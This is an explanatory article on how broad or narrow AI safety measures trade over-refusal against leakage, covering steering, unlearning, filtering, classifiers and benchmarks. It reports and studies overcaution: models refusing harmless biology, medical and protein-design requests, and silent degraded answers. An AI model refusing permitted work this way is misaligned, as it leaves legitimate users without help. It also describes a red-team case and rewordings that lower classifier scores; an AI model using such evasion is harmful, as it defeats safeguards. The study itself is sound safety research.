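# Broad or narrow targets in AI safety interventions: over-refusal against leakage

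## What it means for a safety measure to be broad or narrow

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safety measures to keep the models from helping people do serious harm. A measure may be extra training that teaches a model to refuse, a change to the model's internal workings, or a separate program that screens inputs and outputs. Every measure needs a target category, the set of requests, outputs or knowledge it should block or remove. A measure's breadth, or level of abstraction, is the width of this category, which can be as wide as a field of science or as narrow as one laboratory task.

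Developers have chosen safety measures of very different breadth. In 2025, Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as wanting to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. A year later, the company launched a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

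### A ladder of categories

The six chemistry categories below form a scale for comparing such choices. They run from broad to narrow, and each lies inside the one above it.

| Target category | Harmless users it takes in | Harms that lie outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | A school student revising photosynthesis; a patient reading a blood test | Fraud, most cyberattacks |
| Chemistry | A student balancing equations; a water-treatment engineer | Biological and nuclear weapons |
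| Toxic chemistry | A poison-control nurse; a pesticide chemist | Explosives |
| Chemical weapons | A historian of the First World War; an arms inspector | Poisoning one person with a household or farm chemical |
| Nerve agents | An emergency doctor; a reporter covering an attack | Other classes of chemical weapon |
| Nerve agent synthesis | A few chemists at laboratories that check compliance with the weapons ban | Help with obtaining or spreading an agent that already exists |

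The entries in both columns are cumulative. A block on chemistry catches the student, and also the nurse, the historian and everyone else on the lower rungs. A block on nerve agents misses other chemical weapons, and also explosives, pathogens and fraud. A broader target on the ladder therefore blocks every harmless user and stops every harm that a narrower one would. The ladder doesn't show how many people each rung covers or how bad each missed harm would be, and the drawbacks of a given breadth depend on both.

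Knowledge or a request is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The toxic chemistry rung includes a lot of dual-use knowledge, because medicines are often developed from poisons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Even the bottom rung has a few legitimate users, so no category completely separates the harmless from the harmful.

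### Two errors, and what counts as harm

Over-refusal is a false positive in which a safety measure blocks, refuses or degrades a harmless request. The typical cases are questions that only sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines the error as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. The pesticide chemist's case is less obvious because her questions do concern toxic substances, and a measure that blocks them may be working as designed. It still counts as over-refusal because she is a harmless user who didn't get an answer.

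Leakage is harmful help that the measure fails to stop (a false negative). It can happen because a request lies outside the target category, where even a flawless detector would let it through, or because the detector fails to recognise a request inside the category. Widening the category addresses only the first cause, and the second requires a better detector.

Developers have to measure the two errors separately, because across models the rate of one barely predicts the rate of the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between a model's over-refusal and its compliance with harmful requests. Loosening a given model's safeguards could still make it comply with more harmful requests. The correlation compares models that differ in skill and training, and a better-trained model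 can do better than a worse one on both measures.

Whether an answer is harmful depends on uplift, the help a model gives a malicious user beyond what that user could get elsewhere. A sentence about nerve agents that appears in any encyclopedia gives no uplift, though it sits on the second-lowest rung. OpenAI's policy for its own models is similar. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Under this policy, a model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted, highly actionable help.

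### Four places to intervene

A measure can act on a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, the activation. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors, so that an activation pointing further along the direction carries more of the concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the usual way to exploit this. Researchers average the activations $h$ on examples of wanted behaviour, subtract the average on examples of unwanted behaviour, and obtain a steering vector:

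$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{unwanted}]$$

To steer a model, researchers replace an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs. The direction $v$ comes from subtracting activations on one set of examples from activations on a contrasting set, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When one set contains requests the model should refuse and the other contains requests it should answer, the subtraction gives the refusal direction. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active features, or latents, out of many thousands, so a researcher can strengthen or remove a single latent. The breadth of these interventions depends on the contrasting examples or on what the chosen latent responds to. A designer can also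 add a gate, a test run on each request to determine whether the intervention applies.

Unlearning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The designer supplies a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose, and usually a retain set of texts whose content it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting those texts. Another method pushes the model's activations on those texts towards random noise. The forget set specifies the intended breadth imperfectly, because it lists texts and the designer usually wants to remove a capability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) distinguishes capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, from knowledge itself, such as a particular fact.

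Developers can also intervene earlier, by removing unwanted texts from the training data before the model learns from them. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered weapons-relevant biology out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. A keyword list flagged documents containing two or more suspect terms, and a small text classifier could then be used to restore the harmless ones. Filters can also be far broader. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. A developer who later finds such a filter too broad has to train the model further on the excluded data.

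The last place is the model's inputs and outputs, where a classifier, a smaller automated system, flags requests and answers that fall in the target category. Anthropic sets the boundary in a constitution, a set of rules on allowed and blocked content, then uses the rules to create training data for the classifier. Because the model itself doesn't change, this kind of measure is the easiest to revise and to vary between customers. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The general public gets it with safeguards that block or limit risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations get wider access.

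### Scope, threshold and response

People who call a safeguard "too strict" may be complaining about any of three settings, and each has a different remedy.

Scope is the set of requests that count as belonging to the category. The category doesn't have to match a whole field. In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a boundary that lets users have the model discover software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. The equivalent on the chemistry ladder would be to allow questions about how nerve agents affect the body and block questions about making them.

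A measure's threshold is the level of suspicion at which it acts. O'Brien and colleagues built two filters with the same target but different strictness. In the final stage of training, the strong filter dropped every document that the keyword list had caught, 9.36% of the total. The weak filter dropped only those that the text classifier also judged unsafe, 4.96% of the total. The researchers deliberately erred towards over-filtering so that they would miss less unsafe text. Anthropic's classifiers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these blocked requests a safety margin.

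A pesticide chemist whose question is blocked cannot tell whether the rules or the classifier's threshold caused it. If the rules cover pesticides, only new rules will help. If they exempt pesticides but the classifier was not sure enough that her question was about one, the developer can either raise the threshold, which increases leakage, or train a classifier that can tell exempt questions from prohibited ones.

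The response is what happens once the measure acts. For years the standard was for a model to either refuse or comply. Yuan and colleagues argue that this pushes developers towards bad scopes, because they must either rule out a field such as virology or risk giving out dangerous detail. Under their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model answers harmless requests fully, gives only high-level guidance where detail would be dangerous, and refuses but suggests safer alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe. During training each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is $h \times s$, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little.

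One experiment compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. The model trained to take the middle course was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. The gap was larger between OpenAI's released models. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, though those two models differ in much besides safety training.

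Partial answers can fail too. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched versions of the same task with different apparent intent, found that some models give unsafe answers even when they answer in abstract terms, and that small changes of wording can flip a model's behaviour. A refusal can also extend beyond the request at issue. The highest of the five severity levels in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a refusal that covers safe neighbouring requests as well.

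Another response is fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model. A student with a homework question loses almost nothing, but a drug researcher who needs the stronger model's abilities may lose most of the value. When Fable 5 uses fallback for a biology question, the user at least sees a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch, another restriction in the same model, affecting AI researchers and developers, gave no notice. The model still replied, but with reduced effectiveness. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, a small share, but a harmless user in that group would have had no reason to complain or look for help elsewhere, which makes this form of over-refusal very hard to count.

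### The level intended and the level reached

A measure may act on a different category from the one its designer chose. Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector from questions about nerve agents and questions about cooking. The difference between the model's average activations on the two groups contains everything that separates them, including chemistry in general, technical vocabulary and a sense of danger. The researcher intended the fifth rung but may have reached the second. Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that a steering intervention can affect several features at once, and that changing the behaviour successfully does not show which features were affected.

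Unlearning has the same problem, and *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured how far the effects spread. It ran unlearning separately on 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics. It then compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, before and after unlearning. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, perplexity rose on average 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively.

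Gradient ascent is a crude method, and it was run without a retain set to hold the rest of the model in place. Two gentler algorithms did less damage but also caused much less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set only 1.05- to 1.65-fold. On average, the ranking of the damage was the same for every algorithm. Wikipedia passages are also a milder test than dual-use science, where harmless material is closely related to the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained texts whose representations lie closest to the forget set lose the most. For a forget set on nerve agents, those texts would probably include the pesticide chemist's material.

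Better methods can narrow the gap. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, records the directions a model's activations occupy on harmless questions from the same field, then prevents the weight changes from acting along them. On one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on the matching harmless questions stayed at 100%. On another, Gemma-3-4B, the method also preserved accuracy on the harmless questions, but compliance with harmful requests fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

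A measure can also reach less than its designer intended. Barez and colleagues point out in their paper on unlearning that a model may rebuild a removed ability from harmless knowledge it has kept. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when someone put it in the prompt. Sometimes a measure reaches a different category that is neither broader nor narrower than the intended one. For example, a model that refuses a question about how to kill a Python process has learned to react to the word "kill" rather than to violence.

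## How breadth sets the rates of over-refusal and leakage

A small formal model separates mistakes in choosing the target category from failures to hit it. Let $H$ be the set of truly harmful requests, $T$ the target category, and $D$ the set of requests that the measure in fact catches. Then

$$\text{over-refusal} = P(D \mid \neg H), \qquad \text{leakage} = P(\neg D \mid H)$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The over-refusal rate is a share of all harmless requests, and the leakage rate is a share of all harmful ones.

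### Specification error and detection error

With a perfect detector, $D$ equals $T$, and every remaining mistake comes from a mismatch between $T$ and $H$. This mismatch is specification error. Detection error is the mismatch between $D$ and $T$. Both kinds can cause over-refusal and leakage, as in this example of a measure aimed at toxic chemistry:

| | Harmless request caught | Harmful request let through |
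|---|---|---|
| Specification error | A pesticide chemist's question, which the rules cover | A request for help with explosives, which the rules leave out |
| Detection error | A student's question about table salt, which the classifier misreads | A nerve agent request in unusual wording, which the classifier misses |

The two rates break down as follows:

$$P(D \mid \neg H) = P(T \mid \neg H) + P(D \cap \neg T \mid \neg H) - P(\neg D \cap T \mid \neg H)$$

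$$P(\neg D \mid H) = P(\neg T \mid H) + P(\neg D \cap T \mid H) - P(D \cap \neg T \mid H)$$

$P(T \mid \neg H)$ and $P(\neg T \mid H)$ are the specification errors, and the terms with a plus sign are the detection errors. The terms with a minus sign are cases where the detector's mistake happens to cancel the designer's. For example, the classifier may fail to recognise the pesticide chemist's question as toxic chemistry, so she gets her answer.

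Narrowing the target from toxic chemistry to nerve agents removes requests from $T$. Removing harmless requests lowers one specification error, $P(T \mid \neg H)$, while removing harmful ones raises the other, $P(\neg T \mid H)$. A better detector reduces both detection errors, but if the target is far too broad, it can increase over-refusal by catching harmless requests in $T$ that a worse detector would have missed.

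A designer can also redraw $T$ to follow $H$ more closely. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, which changed $T$, and retrained the classifier on the new rules, which changed $D$.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests. Of these, 30,000 concern biology, and 10 of the biology requests come from people planning an attack. The developer can block nearly all biology requests, or only those on a few dangerous topics.

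| | Broad block | Narrow block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests stopped | 27,000 | 300 |
| Over-refusal across all traffic | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| Over-refusal within biology | 90% | 1% |
| Malicious requests missed, on average | 0.1 | 1 |
| Leakage | 1% | 10% |

The broad block stops 26,700 more harmless requests and catches 0.9 more malicious ones. It is worth having only if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed malicious request}}{\text{cost of a wrongful block}} > \frac{27{,}000 - 300}{1 - 0.1} \approx 29{,}700$$

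Suppose each wrongful block costs the user a dollar's worth of time. The broad block is then worthwhile if a missed request does more than $29,700 of damage on average. It would be justified even if only one missed request in 330,000 led to an attack that did $10 billion of damage. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so two people who agree on every error rate can still disagree about whether the broad block is justified.

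The break-even figure also depends on the response. If the developer falls back to a weaker model, and this does a harmless user a tenth as much harm as a refusal, the 26,700 extra blocks do as much harm as 2,670 refusals. The broad block is then worth it if a missed malicious request does more harm than about 2,970 refusals. This assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker no real help. The figure also falls tenfold if there are 100 malicious requests instead of 10.

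The calculation gives every wrongful block the same weight, which is unrealistic. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of the harm models do by withholding medical help, criticises existing over-refusal scores for counting a refusal to tell a joke the same as a refusal to triage a patient. A developer who knows that a field contains urgent requests should treat wrongful blocks there as more harmful.

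Missed requests also differ in how much harm they do. A miss gives an attacker little uplift if another company's model would have helped equally well. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 dangerous or dual-use biology prompts, and the most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379. The study counted any substantive answer without checking whether it was accurate or usable, so a stronger model could still add a lot to what an attacker can get from a permissive one.

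### The safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score $s$ for how likely it is to be in the target category, and acts when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. A developer creates a safety margin by lowering the threshold to $\tau - m$ while keeping the scope $T$ fixed. The margin consists of the probably harmless requests that score between $\tau - m$ and $\tau$. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that under this approach a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's.

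The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores slightly too low, and it also guards against small drops in score that users cause on purpose. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 and an attacker finds a rewording that lowers the score to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 lets the reworded request through, but a threshold of 0.2 still catches it. The same trick could lower a borderline request from 0.6 to 0.1 and get it past the lower threshold, but the answer would be unlikely to be dangerous.

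Anthropic says that in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the technique had reached only borderline tasks that the safeguards block out of caution. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the uplift was small. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

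A margin doesn't help with harmful requests outside $T$, or against a technique that makes dangerous requests look entirely innocent. It also blocks harmless requests that score just below the old threshold, and a dual-use field probably has many of these. In practice, margin and scope can be hard to separate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless, and its category of low-risk dual-use work overlaps considerably with the margin.

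### Why most flagged requests are harmless

In the worked example, the broad block catches 27,000 harmless requests and an average of 9.9 malicious ones, so only about one blocked request in 2,700 is malicious. Even under the narrow block the figure is 9 in 309, or about 3%. The share of flagged requests that are truly harmful is called precision. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of software that detects fraudulent websites, gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

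$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1 - L)\,r}{(1 - L)\,r + O\,(1 - r)}$$

where $L$ is leakage, $O$ is over-refusal and $r$ is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. When $r$ is tiny, the harmless requests so outnumber the harmful ones that even a very small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If 10 requests in a million are malicious, it flags about 1,000 harmless requests and 10 malicious ones, so its precision is about 1%. On a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, its precision would be 99.9%. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) states that if the false-positive rate is higher than the base rate, most flags are false even when the classifier misses nothing. For half the flags to be right in this example, the classifier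 could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

This problem is familiar in computer security, where attacks are also rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision, but warns that precision is misleading if the test data contain too many attacks. When precision is low, a flag by itself is weak evidence that a user is malicious. This gives developers a reason to prefer responses that barely inconvenience harmless users over automatic bans.

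### Test sets for over-refusal and leakage

Precision depends on real traffic, which outside researchers rarely see. They can still estimate over-refusal and leakage by testing a model on a set of harmless prompts and a set of harmful ones. Each rate is calculated from only one set, so it depends heavily on which prompts that set contains but not on the relative sizes of the two sets.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, innocent meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another places violent words in a safe context, such as a video game. The paper also includes 200 unsafe counterparts with minimal changes, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. These identify models that score well on the safe questions by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 with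 its original instructions fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attributed this to the model being overly sensitive to particular words.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. A lightly safeguarded model wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also has 600 toxic prompts for comparison. In a check against expert labels, the voting models wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues therefore estimate that up to about 1.8% of the supposedly safe prompts are harmful, so a small share of the refusals counted as errors are correct.

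In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran both tests in August 2026 on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He also used FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and two widely used sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. For Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier also blocked a substantial share of the prompts.

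| Test set | Kind of prompt | Refusals written by the six models | Further prompts blocked by Opus 5's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | Harmless | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 80.8–97.8% | 16.3% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7–98.4% | 34.6% |

XSTest has become too easy to separate current models, since 0.4% is a single question. The harder sets still separate them and are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the rates depend heavily on which prompts were selected. Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% of XSTest, 32.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 45.2% of FalseReject. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that average refusal rates rose sharply when OR-Bench-style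 prompts were narrowed to those closest to a model's own boundary between safe and unsafe.

Measured rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, the lowest rate of the six, but adding the classifier's blocks brings the total to 23.6%, the third highest. Leaving out those blocks would also overstate leakage. On HarmBench, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 59.7% of the harmful prompts, and the classifier stopped another 34.6%. Automatic scoring can also mislead. Jordan found that a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate across all his prompts at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers.

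Sets of harmful prompts can also be too easy, because many of the prompts use everyday words that models have learned to recognise. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *SoSBENCH*, a set of 3,000 harder prompts across chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They took hazardous terms from regulations, added synonyms that only a specialist would know, and kept prompts that had drawn harmful answers from small, weakly safeguarded models. DeepSeek-R1 gave policy-violating answers to 84.9% of the prompts and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. Both models are now old, and the selection method favours prompts that draw harmful answers. A policy-violating answer also may not provide uplift, since it could be wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

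Early results suggested that models could reduce leakage only by refusing more harmless requests. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on OR-Bench and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the shares of toxic and safe prompts they rejected. Later papers, including *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, have not found this pattern. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation across 72 models, which wrongly refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Better models probably explain some of the change. The hard OR-Bench prompts probably also contribute, because they lie close to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, where extra caution causes the most wrongful refusals.

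### Biology and medicine

Newer scientific benchmarks test this boundary directly. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 biology prompts: 249 on topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 on dual-use research, and 144 on related biology that a model should always answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the first two groups, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered over 98%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts most often, and their wrongful refusals clustered in themes close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety.

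Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced leakage without much increase in over-refusal. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate on dangerous and dual-use prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. In May all of the refusals came from the model itself, but by July almost all came from a filter on the API. These changes are consistent with a reduction in detection error, though Google may also have changed the target.

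*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models react to the risk or to the task. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that differ only in the target protein: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. It scores each of 19 models with Youden's $J$, the refusal rate on the most dangerous group minus the refusal rate on the harmless group. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0.

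Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about 33% of the harmless prompts and all of the dual-use ones. Opus 4.7 also refused all of the dual-use prompts, but it refused 76.6% of the harmless ones, so $J$ fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, 0.79, because it refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and only 3.0% of the harmless ones.

If the dual-use group stands in for $H$, then $J = 1 - \text{over-refusal} - \text{leakage}$, which gives a percentage point of either error the same weight. In the worked example, one point of over-refusal is about 10,000 harmless requests and one point of leakage is a tenth of a malicious request. One missed request therefore counts as much as 100,000 wrongful blocks, and the broad block would have the higher $J$. A developer who considers one missed request as bad as fewer than 29,700 wrongful blocks would choose the narrow block.

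The dual-use group is also an imperfect stand-in for $H$. Its prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so many people who send such requests are harmless. Marshall and colleagues count refusing a dual-use prompt as correct for the general public, but recommend that verified researchers get an answer. The benchmark therefore counts refusing a virologist without verified access as a success, even though this is over-refusal in the sense used here.

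Risks that a request's wording doesn't reveal are even harder to handle. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published work and 46 tasks with such hidden dangers. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones, and nearly every model and agent setup refused the routine tasks more often. The safeguards seem to have reacted to alarming vocabulary, which honest researchers use freely. Test designers can control for vocabulary by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses similar keywords, as *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) does.

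### Averages over all traffic

The broad block in the worked example has an over-refusal rate of 2.7%, which sounds tolerable. Yet it stops 90% of harmless biology requests. An overall rate is an average of the rates in each field, weighted by the field's share $w_f$ of harmless traffic:

$$P(D \mid \neg H) = \sum_f w_f \, P(D \mid \neg H, f)$$

Biology makes up 3% of the traffic, so even blocking the whole field could not push the overall refusal rate above 3%. The refusal rates developers report for deployed models are also averages over all traffic.

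Measured over-refusal is also concentrated in certain topics. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe XSTest questions overall, but 52% of those about the private details of fictional characters. Weidener and colleagues found that four Claude models together refused 10.1% of harmless prompts about predicting protein structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes.

Over-refusal can look rare on general medical tests, even though refusal rates on some other biomedical tests are high. In *HealMed* (2026), four commercial models explicitly refused between 0% and 0.44% of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rate, refusing 2% of questions in Zulu but none in English. On the mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Opus 5 refused 1.6% and Fable 5 refused 0.5%. All three of Fable 5's refusals concerned neurodegenerative disease, while those of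 Opus 5 clustered around psychiatric medication and clinicians' questions about patient care. By contrast, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%.

Leakage can concentrate in the same way. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, the four models with the highest refusal rates on dangerous and dual-use prompts each refused over 94% of them. One theme, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the prompts these models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in that theme.

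## How models represent broad and narrow categories

An intervention on a model's activations can target one category alone only if the model represents that category separately from broader and narrower ones. Nerve agents are a kind of chemical weapon, and chemical weapons are a topic within chemistry, so a text about nerve agents probably also activates the model's representations of both broader categories. A designer who wants to suppress only one of these three representations has to know how they overlap.

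### Parent and child vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what the overlap should look like in a model's final layer. There the model has one vector for the text so far and one vector $g$ for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector, and a higher score makes the token more likely to come next. Adding a vector $v$ to the text's vector therefore changes a token's score by $v \cdot g$.

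A category $w$ is a set of tokens, and $z$ is a child of $w$ if every token in $z$ is also in $w$. A vector $\ell_w$ represents the category if adding it makes the category more likely without favouring any of its children. For example, adding the animal vector should make the model more likely to write about animals but no more likely to choose mammals over birds. This requires every animal token to have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, and every other token to have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues set the length of $\ell_w$ so that the shared dot product equals its squared length, and prove that

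$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

In other words, the vector that separates a child from its parent is orthogonal (at right angles) to the parent's vector.

Suppose a tiny vocabulary has three chemistry tokens: one for nerve agents, $(3,0,0)$, one for pesticides, $(0,3,0)$, and one for medicines, $(0,0,3)$. All other tokens have zeros in these coordinates. The chemistry vector is then $(1,1,1)$, which has a dot product of 3 with each chemistry token, and the nerve agent vector is $(3,0,0)$. Their difference is $(2,-1,-1)$, and its dot product with the chemistry vector is $2-1-1=0$. Subtracting each vector from the text's vector changes the scores as follows:

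| Vector subtracted | Nerve agents | Pesticides | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Nerve agents | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nerve agents minus chemistry | −6 | +3 | +3 |

Subtracting the chemistry vector acts as a broad block, and subtracting the nerve agent vector acts as a narrow one. Subtracting the difference between the two vectors moves the model from nerve agents to the rest of chemistry. If real models were this tidy, a designer could choose to block at any level of the category hierarchy.

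Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For nouns, they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words' dot products with the vector were close to the predicted value, while those of random words were near zero. Adding the vector that leads from plants to animals raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across individual mammal–reptile pairs.

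### Doubts about the geometry

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that the orthogonality is mostly an artefact. It applies the same code to other categories and finds that joy and sadness, which are opposites, also come out nearly orthogonal, as do nonsense categories filled with random objects. The pattern appears even when untrained vectors replace the model's token vectors.

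This is partly because the method first rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes them towards right angles. Even without rescaling, random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.02. The toy vocabulary above has the same weakness, because its sums would be the same if its three tokens stood for unrelated things, such as nerve agents and teapots.

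Park and colleagues controlled for some of this. When they replaced a category's parent with a random category, the cosine was far from zero. They also estimated parent and child from separately drawn samples of words. The real vectors remained orthogonal, but shuffling the vectors among the words gave a cosine of around −0.2. The real vectors therefore contain information about the hierarchy. But orthogonality is too easy to obtain to be good evidence that a model treats a given category as a unit.

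Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. Words close together in a hierarchy appear together more often in text, and Nava and Wyart prove that this alone produces a hierarchical geometry. The directions with the most variance separate the broadest branches, and those with less variance separate finer branches. They found this pattern in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, an older and much simpler way of turning words into vectors. At the decay rate they fitted to a small tree of organisms, the split between plants and animals has about 1.5 times the variance of the split between birds and fish. On the chemistry ladder, the direction separating nerve agents from pesticides would similarly have less variance than the one separating chemistry from other subjects, and would probably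 be harder to estimate from a limited set of examples.

### Reading a category and changing it

Designers usually steer a model in its middle layers, which Park and colleagues did not study. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied these layers in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They learned a linear map from the activation for a child concept, such as Tokyo, to the activation for its parent concept, Japan, and used the map to compute a vector for each parent. They then checked whether these vectors identified the right parent for new examples. In a separate steering test, they subtracted one parent's vector, added another's, and checked whether the model preferred the new parent. The ranges below cover the four models.

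| Hierarchy | Parent identified correctly | Parent changed by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 90–98% | 46–75% |
| Persons | 85–92% | 25–69% |
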